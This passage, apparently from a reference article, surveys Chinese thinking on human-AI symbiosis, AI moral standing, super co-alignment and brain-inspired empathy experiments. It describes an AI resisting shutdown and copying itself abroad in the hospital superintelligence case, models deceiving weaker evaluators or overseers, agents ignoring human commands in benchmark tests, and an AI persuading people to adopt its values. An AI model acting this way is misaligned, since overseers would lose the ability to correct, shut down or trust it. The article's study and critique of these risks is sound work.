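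The Principles also give AI some protection against destruction. They say humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for humanity's overall benefit, unless those groups pose an "extreme existential risk" to human existence. This threshold is very high, and a superintelligence that put everyone out of work, or took over every government without killing anyone, might not meet it. The Principles also don't specify how probable extinction has to be. If a one in a hundred chance is enough, people could act early, but if extinction has to be more likely than not, they might act too late.

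The rule protects groups, so people have more freedom to end a single system. But each system should protect its own existence as long as this doesn't endanger the existence of humans or other intelligent beings. The exception is a system that has broken the law and been condemned by a legal decision.

### Shutting down a superintelligence that nobody understands

Suppose a superintelligence has managed a country's hospitals for ten years and has harmed no one. Its engineers can no longer follow its reasoning, and they want to switch it off permanently. Several of the principles apply.

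| Principle | What it requires in this case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for life | People may threaten superintelligence as a group only under extreme existential risk | Against shutdown, if this is the only one |
| Empathy | People should treat it as they would want it to treat them | Against |
| Existence protection | It should protect itself without endangering others | Against, and it may resist |
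| AI privacy | People may not pry without an actual danger, but it must explain what concerns them | Against forced inspection |
| Values, rights and autonomy | Each side should respect the other's choices | Unclear |
| Mutual trust | It should find ways to communicate and be suitably transparent | For, if it refuses |
| Creators' responsibility | People should check and verify what they build | For, if they no longer can |
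| Constraint mechanisms | It must comply with the law | For, if the law demands shutdown |

The worst conflict is between the engineers' responsibility as creators and their respect for life. They have a duty to verify the system but can't. Their failure to understand it is not evidence of an extreme risk, so they aren't allowed to end it if it is the only superintelligence. The privacy principle also restricts the inspection that might show whether it poses such a risk. The document doesn't rank its principles or name anyone to settle conflicts between them. Meanwhile, the system could copy itself to computers abroad, apparently without breaking the rules.

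A parliament might try to resolve this by requiring every superintelligence to be intelligible to auditors. If a system failed the audit, a court could order its end. But superintelligences are supposed to help write such laws, and the one that failed would object. It could also complain that the new law punished it for something that was legal when its engineers built it.

The Principles would probably favour talks first, in which the superintelligence would explain its decisions in terms that people could follow and the engineers would leave it running. But engineers who don't understand the system can't tell whether its explanations are honest. A temporary pause looks like a better compromise, though the Principles don't discuss one. People would object to being put under anaesthetic for a year against their will, so the empathy principle still counts against pausing, but much less than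 against destruction. The case is simpler under the 2021 Norms, which let people stop any AI system at any time.

### Would a superintelligence be kinder than people?

The Principles base their confidence in coexistence on the definition of a superintelligence as surpassing humans in every cognitive ability. They place empathy and altruism within social intelligence, which is one of those abilities, and conclude that a superintelligence will "likely far surpass" humans in both.

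The second step is the weak one. Empathy can mean knowing what someone feels or sharing the feeling, while altruism means acting for the other person's good. A good swindler knows what people feel but may not share their feelings or act for their good. Zeng himself separates the three in his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, which list cognitive empathy, emotional empathy and altruism as steps from self-perception to moral AI. His laboratory has tried to build some of these steps in brain-inspired models, which would be unnecessary if intelligence alone were enough. Defining superintelligence to include altruism doesn't help either, because a brilliant but indifferent machine would be just as dangerous even if it didn't count as a superintelligence.

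Liu and colleagues took the idea of the treacherous turn from Bostrom, who also named the general objection the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Learning more about the world helps a system reach its goals, and may teach it a great deal about people's feelings, without changing those goals. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips. The thesis is only that such a system is possible. How likely it is depends on how people build AI.

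One reply is that the paper-clip machine is too stupid rather than too clever. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that anyone who asks for paper clips also implicitly wants the machine to leave food and other necessities alone, so a machine that misses this has failed to understand the request. This reply works for systems that misread instructions. But Xia accepts that a superintelligence might understand perfectly what people mean and follow its own purposes anyway, which is the objection's point.

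Zeng's reply is now more cautious. In 2026 he hoped for a "superaltruistic" superintelligence but asked what would happen if it turned out to be "super-malevolent". His ideal is for AI to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, beyond the rules people impose on it. The 2023 Principles already asked developers to build systems with increasing empathy, so they never relied entirely on empathy emerging by itself. This version of the argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it no longer offers the reassurance of the original, because a developer who neglected empathy might get a superintelligence without any.

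*Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, an online proposal for a new field of research, advocates symbiosis but predicts that superintelligence will probably put its own preservation first and disregard human values. Humans would then have to look for ways to survive alongside it.

### Humans and ants

In a November 2025 lecture at Peking University, Zeng compared humanity's position under a superintelligence to that of ants under humans. According to the host's summary, Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025), he said a chatbot asked about people and ants usually lists uses for ants, such as medicine, jam and animal feed. He admired ants' social order and asked whether people who feared superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants.

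The comparison works as a warning, because a builder can pour concrete over an ants' nest without hating ants or even knowing they are there. But the comparison is harder to reconcile with the argument about empathy. Humans surpass ants in empathy and every other cognitive ability, yet people still build over their nests. Zeng could answer that some people do protect insects, and that a being with far more empathy would do so more consistently. But human history offers only limited support for expecting beings to care more about less intelligent ones as their own intelligence grows.

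Zeng also uses the comparison to criticise human conduct. The *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* similarly state that if humans can't live in harmony with existing life, new forms of intelligent life are less likely to live in harmony with humans, but they don't explain how one would lead to the other. AI systems might imitate people, since they learn from what people write and do, including their lists of uses for ants. In that case, developers might achieve more by choosing better training material than by protecting ants, although there are other good reasons to protect them.

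Unlike ants, which had no say in what humans would be like, people can still decide what kind of AI to build, or whether to build superintelligence at all. In an interview before the lecture, Zeng said that AI might remain a tool, become a partner or turn into an adversary, depending mainly on how people build it.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the American computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses ants to raise a different problem. He argues that humans would find it difficult to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it were willing to obey. If ants could give people orders, they might ask for sugar, but they could hardly ask for a ban on a pesticide. People who wanted to help would have to guess what was good for ants. A kind superintelligence might have to guess what was good for humans, who might not like its conclusions.

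### *Gongsheng*

The Chinese word for symbiosis, *gongsheng*, combines characters meaning "together" and "live" or "grow". In biology, symbiosis can include parasitism, but in philosophy and politics *gongsheng* usually has a warmer sense of different beings living and developing together. One translation is "co-becoming", the name of a project that the Berggruen Institute, a research institute with a centre in China, launched in August 2021. The project's workshops led to a book, *Gongsheng Across Contexts*, in January 2024, according to the institute's *Co-becoming*.

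Song Bing, who directs the China centre, argues in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that none of China's three main philosophical traditions gives humans a supreme place in the universe. Confucians and Daoists think of heaven, earth and humanity as a trinity in which people flourish by following the laws of nature, though Confucians leave more room for human initiative. Daoist teaching already includes many immortals, so a digital super-being would be another. Buddhists teach that all sentient beings are equal and deserve compassion.

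Song thinks this outlook, together with a long-standing acceptance of change, helps explain why there is less panic about AI in China than in the West. She also gives the simpler reason that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will surpass humans. In that case, their calm would have little to do with harmony, and it would be misplaced if they were wrong.

Zeng uses the same traditions to describe the character that AI should have. In his slides, he presents AGI and superintelligence as a Confucian exemplary person, a Daoist "man of pure soul" or a Buddha. He also cites the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil and that knowledge and action are one. Wang was describing the human mind, and there is no particular reason to expect the same innate knowledge in a machine. If his teaching did hold for machines, a superintelligence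 that understood what was right would also do it, and the orthogonality thesis would be false.

The traditions don't clearly support a right to exist for AI. Song notes that AI is not a "natural" development, so respect for natural ways of life may sometimes mean suppressing it. She adds that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed about AI, because Confucianism is founded on family ties and machines may take over the care of elderly parents. Buddhism treats sentient beings as equals, so this equality would extend to AI only if AI could feel.

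Song later proposed a basis for respect that requires neither life nor consciousness. In a University of Tokyo lecture in *Ideas for a Changing World*, Song (2025) classed AI systems as *wu*, a word for things in general, including people, animals and tools. She quoted the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai, who called all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. This would let people regard today's AI as a companion without settling whether it has feelings. However, it gives AI little protection, because stones count as companions too. Caring for inanimate things mainly means not wasting or wantonly destroying them, so an engineer could still switch off a system for a good reason.

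### Xia Yonghong's value symbiosis

Xia, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, begins the argument for symbiosis with the technical problem of aligning AI. Developers try to do this either by representing human values in the system, through rules or labelled examples, or by rewarding behaviour that people approve of. Xia argues that both methods fail because so much common sense is unwritten skill, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift or how to move when nursing a patient.

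A system also has to identify which facts matter. To show the difficulty, Xia retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which a robot must fetch a battery from a room containing a time bomb. Both are on the same trolley, and the robot wheels out the bomb along with the battery. An improved robot tries to work out every consequence of moving the trolley and is still calculating when the bomb explodes. The next model tries to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and also runs out of time. Humans can tell which facts matter because their bodies have needs, which make some facts important and others not.

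Xia therefore thinks engineers would have to build AI with a vulnerable body that it must work to maintain, as living things do. Such a machine would develop its own values, which might be hostile to humans. People could no longer simply install the values they wanted. To deal with this, Xia proposes replacing one-way alignment with "value symbiosis", which has two principles.

The first is mutual benefit, meaning each side should do better because the other exists. Xia borrows the ecological rule that two species competing for the same niche cannot both last. Machines might prefer deserts to sunny fields, or do heavy and dangerous work while people write poetry and philosophy. Each side would also supply something the other couldn't produce, with machines processing data and people generating electricity.

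The second principle is mutual recognition, under which humans and machines value each other as ends and not only for their usefulness. Xia observes that people have fought wars over religion and ideology as well as resources, so material interdependence might not keep the peace. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor's politics of difference, Xia wants human and machine communities to respect each other's distinct values. For that, they would need some shared experience, and the machines would need a capacity for empathy.

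The argument from common sense looks weaker now than when Xia submitted the paper in March 2024, because language models without bodies have learned many unwritten social rules from text. Nursing and other physical skills still support Xia's argument better. The argument from mutual benefit has a more basic problem, which is that a superintelligence could learn to run power stations and would then not need people for electricity. Xia foresees this and says that people must not let it master the production of every resource or become more general than humans. But a system limited in this way would not surpass humans in everything, and the symbiosis would depend on people keeping it limited. Assigning machines the dangerous jobs is also hard to reconcile with recognising them as ends in themselves.

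Mutual recognition needs a limit as well, because people cannot be expected to respect a machine community whose values include eliminating them. *An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment*, a reply to this approach, argues that values that develop from the bottom up cannot replace norms from above. It proposes one general test, which is whether a way for humans and machines to live together could become a universal rule. Either side could revise particular goals, but only by giving the fullest reasons it could. The test would exclude machines that wanted to eliminate humans, but it puts symbiosis back within the alignment framework that Xia wanted to replace. Xia ultimately doesn't choose between the two approaches, reasoning that they belong to different stages of technology.

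### Should AI have moral standing?

A being has moral standing if people owe it consideration for its own sake. Zeng and his colleagues would grant AI this standing when it is alive, and Xia when it has purposes and values of its own. Others want to change the whole relationship between humans and AI. Sun and Wang, of Southeast University in Nanjing, warn in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (2026) that values may start to flow from AI to humans, beginning with deception and ending in a kind of colonisation. They partly blame human-centred thinking and want a balance between humans and AI as two subjects. This remedy is surprising, since recognising AI as a subject might make it easier for AI to impose its values. Li and Wu, in their essay on AI as a new species in *A Grand Global Collaboration*, urge humanity to treat AI as an emerging civilisation with which it must coexist.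 Li is an economist at Tsinghua University, so the idea has support outside philosophy and AI research.

Supporters of human-centred ethics can accept close cooperation with machines and still reject all this. Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi (2024), in *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, for example, keep the word "symbiosis" but want to make its governance human-centred again. On a human-centred view, AI exists to serve people, and only their interests can justify protecting it.

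The practical case for this view is strong. For the foreseeable future, companies and governments will own the most capable systems, so in practice an AI's owner will be able to use any right the AI has. A company could cite its model's privacy to keep inspectors out, or the model's autonomy to avoid responsibility for what the model did. Rights for AI would also make some mistakes harder to undo. People who deny a system the right to exist can grant that right later, but a superintelligence that has used it to make itself secure may not let them take it back.

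The best reply is that a conscious machine could suffer, and its suffering would matter even if recognising it were inconvenient. Zeng and his colleagues also attach conditions to most of the rights they propose. Humans would respect an AI's autonomy only if this doesn't harm people, and its privacy only if it poses no actual danger. The human-centred side can answer that these conditions are useful only if people can detect harm in time and still have the power to act.

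Both sides could avoid much of the dispute by agreeing not to build conscious AI until they understood consciousness better. This would reduce the risk of mistreating a being that can suffer, or of giving up human interests for a machine that feels nothing. But the Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI call for developers to create consciousness gradually, on the view that AGI is impossible without it and that AI will be safer with it.

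## Super co-alignment and the experiments on machine empathy

In 2025 Zeng Yi and 15 co-authors published a technical plan for reaching the kind of society that the symbiosis principles describe. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans and living AI should shape their shared values together, so that both adapt. The team posted five versions between 24 April and 28 June. *Redefining Superalignment* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the same framework. It has 14 authors, and the first is Zhao Feifei, a member of Zeng's laboratory. Nobody could apply the plan to a large model as it stands, but the laboratory has built small agents to try out one part of it.

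### The case against one-way alignment

Companies usually align language models with human feedback, rewarding the answers that people prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes software that reviewers cannot follow, they may reward code that only looks safe. Zeng's team expects the method to fail completely with a superintelligence, because human judgment limits what the system can learn about human values.

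Researchers have proposed two main ways around this. In scalable oversight, people supervise work they could not judge alone. They use AI assistants, divide the work into parts they can check, or have AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one, in the hope that the stronger model will learn the intended task without copying the weaker one's mistakes. *Redefining Superalignment* acknowledges early successes, including an experiment in which GPT-4 kept much of its ability when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. The team objects that a strong model may learn to deceive a weaker evaluator, which would then report no problems.

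They also see no reason why a superintelligence should, or would, keep conventional human values when it could work out better ones for a society where humans are no longer the most intelligent. They therefore think that imposing human values on it unilaterally cannot accommodate its autonomy.

The argument about supervision is much stronger than the other, but it doesn't imply that humans and AI should set values together. If people can't check a superintelligence's software, they can hardly check its suggestions for improving morality, which are harder to test.

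### Oversight from outside

The plan has two halves, which the team considers equally necessary. The first is external oversight. One automated system would assess an AI's values along many dimensions, and another would look for the cause of any problem so that engineers could correct it. Humans would make the final decision. For example, if a hospital's AI started discharging elderly patients too early, the evaluation system would detect the pattern, the diagnostic system might trace it to a training signal that rewarded short stays, and the hospital would decide what to change.

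Finding the cause matters because good behaviour in tests may be deceptive. But the people making the final decision would depend on reports from automated evaluators, and their decision would be worth little if those reports were wrong. Evaluators of a superintelligence would either be weaker than it, and open to the deception that the team fears, or about as capable, and in need of supervision themselves.

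The external half of the team's plan is also supposed to provide inviolable red lines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI should "automatically reconstruct safety boundaries" through its own reasoning as human values change. Perhaps humans would fix a few absolute limits and let the AI adjust the rest, but the team doesn't specify which limits would be fixed.

Zeng's laboratory and its partner institutes have since worked on automated evaluation. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 large language models on 94 kinds of risk, with and without five methods of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. Most models did well on familiar problems such as hateful content. They did much worse as agents, where some kept pursuing a goal and disregarded human commands to intervene. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was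 more vulnerable on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2, which is evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically bring better behaviour. The benchmark covers the automated part of the plan better than the explanatory part, because engineers can learn more from a high failure rate about where a model is weak than about why.

### From a sense of self to morality

The second half, intrinsic alignment, is meant to make an AI want to behave well. It begins with a sense of self, by which the team means that the AI perceives its own body, remembers its experiences, and knows what it can do and what effects its actions have. The AI next learns to tell itself from others. It can then develop theory of mind (working out what others believe and intend) and affective empathy (sharing what they feel). The team expects moral intuition to grow out of these abilities, followed by moral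 reasoning and unprompted altruism.

This order comes from research on the evolution of morality, mainly the philosopher Patricia Churchland's *Braintrust*. On this account, morality began with mammals caring for their young, and this care gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. Separation and exclusion cause distress, while affection and approval are rewarding, so animals have reasons of their own to look after one another.

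Parental care is a good model in one respect, because it is a rare case of a far more capable being reliably serving a helpless one. But natural selection produced it by favouring parents whose offspring survived, whereas AI systems have no offspring and companies select them for usefulness and sales. Evolution also left humans hostile to outsiders, so an AI that developed along mammalian lines might care deeply about other AIs and regard people as outsiders.

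The team also cites Wang Yangming's *Instructions for Practical Living*. In its best-known lines, Wang says that the mind in itself is neither good nor evil, that good and evil appear when intentions arise, that innate knowledge tells them apart, and that self-cultivation means doing good and removing evil. Intrinsic alignment is similar in that the team wants an AI to distinguish good from evil and act accordingly without being ordered to. But Wang wanted people to clear away the selfish desires that obscured their innate knowledge, whereas an engineer has to build that knowledge into an AI.

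Under the plan, developers would have to instil self-awareness and empathy while AI is still controllable, as one teaches a child, so that it remembers what weakness was like when it becomes strong. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting" for the most advanced systems, but concedes that giving up control carries considerable risks.

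A model's early lessons may not last, however. Unlike a child's upbringing, they can be overwritten in an afternoon. Sun and Wang point to research from February 2025 by Truthful AI, University College London and others, in which further training on computer code caused apparently well-aligned models to misbehave in many unrelated areas.

### BrainCog

The laboratory builds its agents with BrainCog, its own open-source software for brain-inspired AI. *Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the software's modules for perception, decision-making, movement, knowledge and social cognition, which together correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain. It also describes using the software to simulate parts of the brains of flies, mice, macaques and humans.

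Its networks consist of spiking neurons. An ordinary artificial neuron passes on a number, whereas a spiking neuron builds up voltage and sends a brief pulse when it reaches a threshold. In a common version, the voltage V changes according to

τ dV/dt = −V + I

where I is the incoming current and τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks away. A weak input leaks out before the neuron can fire, while a strong one produces frequent pulses. The neurons often learn by timing. If one regularly fires just before another, the connection between them becomes stronger.

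These features make the networks more like a brain than most AI systems are, but they don't show that the networks feel anything. A module named after an area of the brain copies some of what neuroscientists think that area does.

The current agents build on two earlier projects. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) describes an agent that recognized when a false belief put another agent in danger, and then helped that agent. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* added the motive the laboratory still uses, in which an agent shares another's distress and helps in order to end its own.

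### An agent that shares distress

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms*, developed this idea in a paper that they revised in November 2025. Two agents, A and B, move around a grid with dangerous squares. A first explores alone. When it meets danger, a group of neurons that represents negative emotion fires, and A's colour changes from green to red. Because these events happen close together, the network links the emotion to the colour by way of "mirror neurons", named after brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. The connection grows by

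Δw = 0.5 × e^(−Δt/20)

where Δt is the gap between two pulses in milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds adds about 0.30, and one of 40 adds only 0.07.

Later, A sees B turn red. The same connections now set off A's own distress neurons, which suppress its simulated dopamine, the chemical that signals reward in the brain. Reaching a rescue point turns B green again, so A's distress stops and its dopamine recovers. The reward from this is

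D = 30 × (S − P)

where S is the actual firing rate of the dopamine neurons and P is the rate that the network predicted. The prediction moves a fifth of the way towards the actual rate at each step. A's total reward is D plus the reward from its own task, which pays 10 for reaching a goal and costs 1 per step.

For example, suppose A is four squares from its own goal when B turns red, and the rescue point is two squares away in the opposite direction. Going straight to the goal earns 10 − 4 = 6. Rescuing B takes two steps and reaching the goal from there takes six more, so A earns 10 + D − 8 = 2 + D. A therefore does better by ignoring B if D is 2 (6 against 4) and by rescuing B if D is 9 (11 against 6).

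In this example, helping is therefore worthwhile when D is above 4. In the experiments, agents began to help when D was more than 47.3% of the sum of D and the task reward, or about 9 for a task reward of 10. The higher threshold is not surprising, because many rescues involved longer detours. The network's learning rule also mainly strengthens connections that were active shortly before a reward, so it doesn't add up the value of a whole route as exactly as this calculation does.

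Zhao and colleagues controlled the level of empathy by suppressing some of the distress neurons. Once training had stabilised, A rescued B in every episode at 95 per cent empathy. It did so in five to nine of every ten episodes at 70 per cent, three to six at 45 per cent, and none at 10 per cent. Agents with moderate empathy helped less often when the rescue point was far away.

They note that this matches psychological findings that more empathetic people behave more altruistically. This is weak support for the model, because D rises with the level of empathy by design. They also describe the agent as following a duty never to remain indifferent to others in distress, although the 2024 abstract called the reward utilitarian. "Utilitarian" fits better, because the agent adds up gains and losses, and at moderate levels of empathy a long walk stops it from helping.

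The second test was a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. When an agent clears a drift, all three gain 6, but the one that cleared it also loses 4. Clearing a drift therefore leaves an agent 2 better off, but it gains more if another agent does the work. Fully empathetic agents cleared an average of 8.53 drifts, compared with 4.60 at 50 per cent empathy and 0.29 at zero.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with four others. A DQN, a standard program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, cleared 4.28 drifts. A version with a simple form of empathy cleared 4.59. Agents that disliked unequal rewards cleared 6.2, and agents that shared their rewards during training cleared 6.71. The new method was clearly the best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of empathy. The DQN had no empathy and still cleared about 15 times as many drifts as the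 laboratory's agents without empathy, so some of the differences must come from the way the networks learn.

There was also a small demonstration with two toddler-sized humanoid Nao robots. One learned to associate a forced bend of its arm with pain, and called out "Stop it!" when an experimenter bent the other robot's arm. The researchers fed the second robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's network, so the first robot did not have to recognise what was happening.

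### The boy who broke the vat

In a well-known Chinese story, the young Sima Guang, later a famous historian, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turned the story into a harder problem than the coloured grid, because the rescue destroys something the agent should normally leave alone.

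Their agent moves around a seven-by-five grid. At each step it can move in one of four directions, smash every vat next to it, or do nothing. Reaching its goal adds 1 to its reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The reward includes nothing for saving people or sparing vats. The decision network is a DQN with three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones. It takes in a map of the grid and scores each of the six actions. It trained for 10,000 episodes.

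The new part is what the researchers call self-imagination. The agent keeps 30 sets of imaginary goals, each of which assigns random rewards to actions in different situations. As it explores the real grid, it records the best result it has found for each set. Call this estimate Q. The agent can then compare an action with doing nothing, across all 30 sets, and see whether the action opens up possibilities or closes them off. Two terms follow from this:

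damage = average of the losses in Q for the agent's own situation

empathy = average change in Q for the other person's situation

The damage term ignores gains, so the agent can't make up for one loss with another benefit. The total reward is

R = (task reward − α × damage + β × empathy) / ((α + β)/2)

where α and β set the importance of each term. Suppose both are 10, and smashing a vat causes damage of 0.2. If the vat is empty, the reward for smashing it is (−0.01 − 2)/10, or about −0.20, so the agent should walk around it. If someone is inside and would gain 0.5, the reward is (−0.01 − 2 + 5)/10, or about +0.30, and the agent should break it.

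The agent can learn that being in a vat is bad by falling into one itself, after which it can't move until the episode ends. It uses its own estimates to value the position of the person in the vat.

Tong and colleagues tested six layouts and then removed the terms in turn. With only the task reward, the agent is an ordinary DQN.

| Layout | Result | Task reward only | Damage term added | Empathy term added | Both added |
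|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the short route | Vats left | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat on the short route | People rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat to one side | People rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Empty vats in a C shape | Vats left | 49.9% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 66.6% |
| Person in the C shape | People rescued | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
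| Rescue that could break an extra vat | People rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| The same layout | Vats left | 97.3% | 100% | 56.1% | 51.9% |

The full agent rescued nearly everyone, even when this required a detour. Empathy DQN, an earlier method that judges another's situation by the agent's own task, mostly rescued people near its route.

In the second row, an agent with no concern for anyone rescued 98.7 per cent of the people when their vat was in its way, and nobody when the vat was to one side. An observer who saw only the first layout would have mistaken the agent for an altruist. A safety test has the same weakness if the system can behave well without giving anything up.

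The results on damage are less impressive than those on rescue. Tong and colleagues write that the full agent avoids smashing vats when nobody is inside, but in the C-shaped layout it left only two-thirds of them intact on average. An agent that spared every vat in two of six training runs and broke half of them in the other four would produce the same average. In the last layout, the agent with the added damage term left slightly fewer vats intact than the agent with empathy alone.

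Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is too simple and that the agent doesn't need to understand human morality. The agent values another's situation under random goals, so it prefers people to have more options, whatever they actually want. For example, it would free a person who was taking a bath. Wanting people to have more options is a good rule in many emergencies, but some people's options are limited for good reason, such as those of a patient in quarantine or a child kept away from a road.

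### From a grid to a superintelligence

These experiments show that a designer can get an agent to help others to its own disadvantage without listing the situations in which it should help. The distress agent also partly answers Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The neurons that register B's distress also lower A's reward, so recognising the distress is already a motive to end it. In that limited sense, knowledge and action are one, as Wang Yangming taught. But because the researchers built in this link, it is evidence only that people could create one, not that it would appear by itself in a superintelligence.

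The experiment's small scale makes it hard to draw broader conclusions. The distress agent has about 16,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and deals with a single emotion shown by a single colour. It can't argue with its designers, hide its intentions or rewrite its reward. A superintelligence might do all three, and the experiment can't test whether empathy would survive that.

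A cleverer agent might also find an easier way to feel better. Seeing B turn green relieves A. If A could paint B green or look away, it would get the same relief while B remained in danger. Humans do this too, for instance by changing the channel during a charity appeal. People may help because they can't easily avoid seeing suffering, but a superintelligence able to alter its own sensors could avoid it completely.

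An AI that learns empathy from its own experience may also fail to understand experiences it cannot have. The agent in the vat experiment understands confinement because vats trap it just as they trap a person. A superintelligence running in many data centres would not drown, age or lose a parent. Its own experience might teach it to sympathise with a server that had lost power, but not with a grieving person. It could learn about grief from books, but that would be closer to theory of mind than to shared feeling.

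Outside Zeng's laboratory, some researchers working on larger models try to make a language model represent itself and others in similar ways, so that it is less likely to deceive them. According to *Artificial Empathy* (2026), the resulting model can look aligned, but the method rests mainly on intuition and requires researchers to identify correctly which internal patterns stand for self and other. A convincing test of the laboratory's theory would put an empathy mechanism into a capable language model, give the model opportunities to fake or avoid concern, and check whether it still helped when helping required a sacrifice and nobody seemed to be watching.

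### Understanding people in order to deceive them

The co-alignment team acknowledges that theory of mind can make an AI more dangerous. A system that knows what its overseers believe can work out how to mislead them. *Redefining Superalignment* cites research in which language models understood false beliefs, created them in other agents and carried out deceptive strategies. In the later ForesightSafety Bench tests, models used deception in social games without being told to.

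The team's plan is for theory of mind and affective empathy to develop together from a sense of self, but language models have already learned a good deal of theory of mind from text, with no comparable sign of affective empathy. The most capable systems therefore already have the ability that helps with deception and may lack the one that is supposed to restrain it.

The team proposes combining fixed principles, empathy and real-time human oversight. This is sensible for present models, since each safeguard may catch what the others miss. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because the team began by arguing that human oversight would fail there. Safety would then depend mostly on empathy, and people would need some way to confirm that it was real. That would be difficult, because a superintelligence with excellent theory of mind would know what real empathy looks like and could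 imitate it.

An empathetic AI can also be deceived. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having B pretend to be in distress half the time when it was safe. Over ten trials, A performed 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. The researchers then had A check whether B's surroundings were actually dangerous. The useless rescues stopped, and A reached its goal in every trial. They acknowledge that the trick was crude and easy to detect, but the result supports their view that theory of mind is worth having despite its risks, because an agent that responds only to feeling will help anyone who appears to be in distress.

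### What would count as success

In ordinary alignment, human values are the target, at least in principle. If people value something and the AI doesn't, the AI is wrong and needs correction. Super co-alignment has no fixed target, because humans must also change their values to fit a symbiotic society.

Suppose people rate the importance of privacy at 8 out of 10 and a superintelligence rates it at 2. They could reach agreement by meeting at 5, by the AI moving to 8, or by the AI persuading people to accept 2. If agreement is the only measure, all three outcomes are equally aligned, and the last would be the easiest for a system much better at arguing than people are. A failure of alignment could then look like a success, and the people concerned would say they were content.

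The team's standard is compatibility with the values of a sustainable symbiotic society. But humans, AGI and superintelligence are supposed to design those values together, so the process being judged would also produce the standard. The team also hopes that superintelligence will stay fundamentally human-centred while discarding human biases and selfishness, but it does not say who would decide what is selfish. For example, many people would save their own child before two strangers, which a superintelligence might consider a bias even though most parents would not.

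The external half of the plan rightly asks AI to keep up as human values develop, since a machine permanently aligned with the majority opinion of 1800 might still be defending slavery. But an AI can follow changes that people make among themselves without helping to bring them about.

One alternative is to judge alignment by its effects. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI as evolving populations. It defines alignment by how AI behaves and how that behavior affects human reproduction, not by the system's internal objectives. No AI can change this measure by persuasion alone, because people can be counted whatever they believe. But it is a poor measure of how well people live, since livestock reproduce in great numbers under human care, and a free and prosperous population may choose to have fewer children.

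A better test might look at how values changed. People would need sources of information that the AI did not control, the freedom to reject its proposals, and the power to reverse changes they regretted. These safeguards would make co-alignment much easier to accept, but they would also give humans a veto, which works only if people can still overrule the AI. The team allows only AGI and superintelligence to help design the shared values, because it considers lesser systems incapable of doing so. The negotiations would therefore begin at about the time people could no longer be sure of enforcing their side of the agreement.

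## Ethics review of AI research, from the 2022 Opinions to the 2026 Measures

Between 2022 and 2026, Chinese officials turned broad principles about science into an ethics review procedure with application forms, votes and deadlines, and AI now has its own version. For example, a Chinese company that wanted to give a chatbot artificial empathy and offer it to lonely people would probably need permission from an ethics review committee first.

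### From the Opinions to the Measures

The Party and the State Council called for ethics review in the Opinions of March 2022 but left the details to the ministries. MOST and nine other bodies supplied them in trial measures issued in September 2023, which took effect on 1 December. According to the translation in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), the measures cover research with human participants or laboratory animals, and any other research that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. AI was therefore already subject to review, but only one paragraph of the standards deals with data and algorithms. Much of the rest, such as the rules on biological samples and animal welfare, suits biomedicine.

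In August 2025 MIIT published draft ethics review measures that covered only AI. Ten bodies, including MIIT and China's Ministry of Science and Technology, issued the final text, dated 20 March 2026. The Measures took effect that day, so laboratories were formally bound by them for about two weeks before MIIT announced them in early April. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from a European standardisation office, gives the announcement date as 2 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes a full English translation, gives it as 3 April.

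The 2023 Measures still apply wherever the 2026 Measures have no rule, so a laboratory has to read the two together.

### What changed after the draft

The table compares the 2025 draft, as CSET translates it, with the final Chinese text.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | Eleven | Ten: the education ministry joined, while the culture ministry and a financial regulator left |
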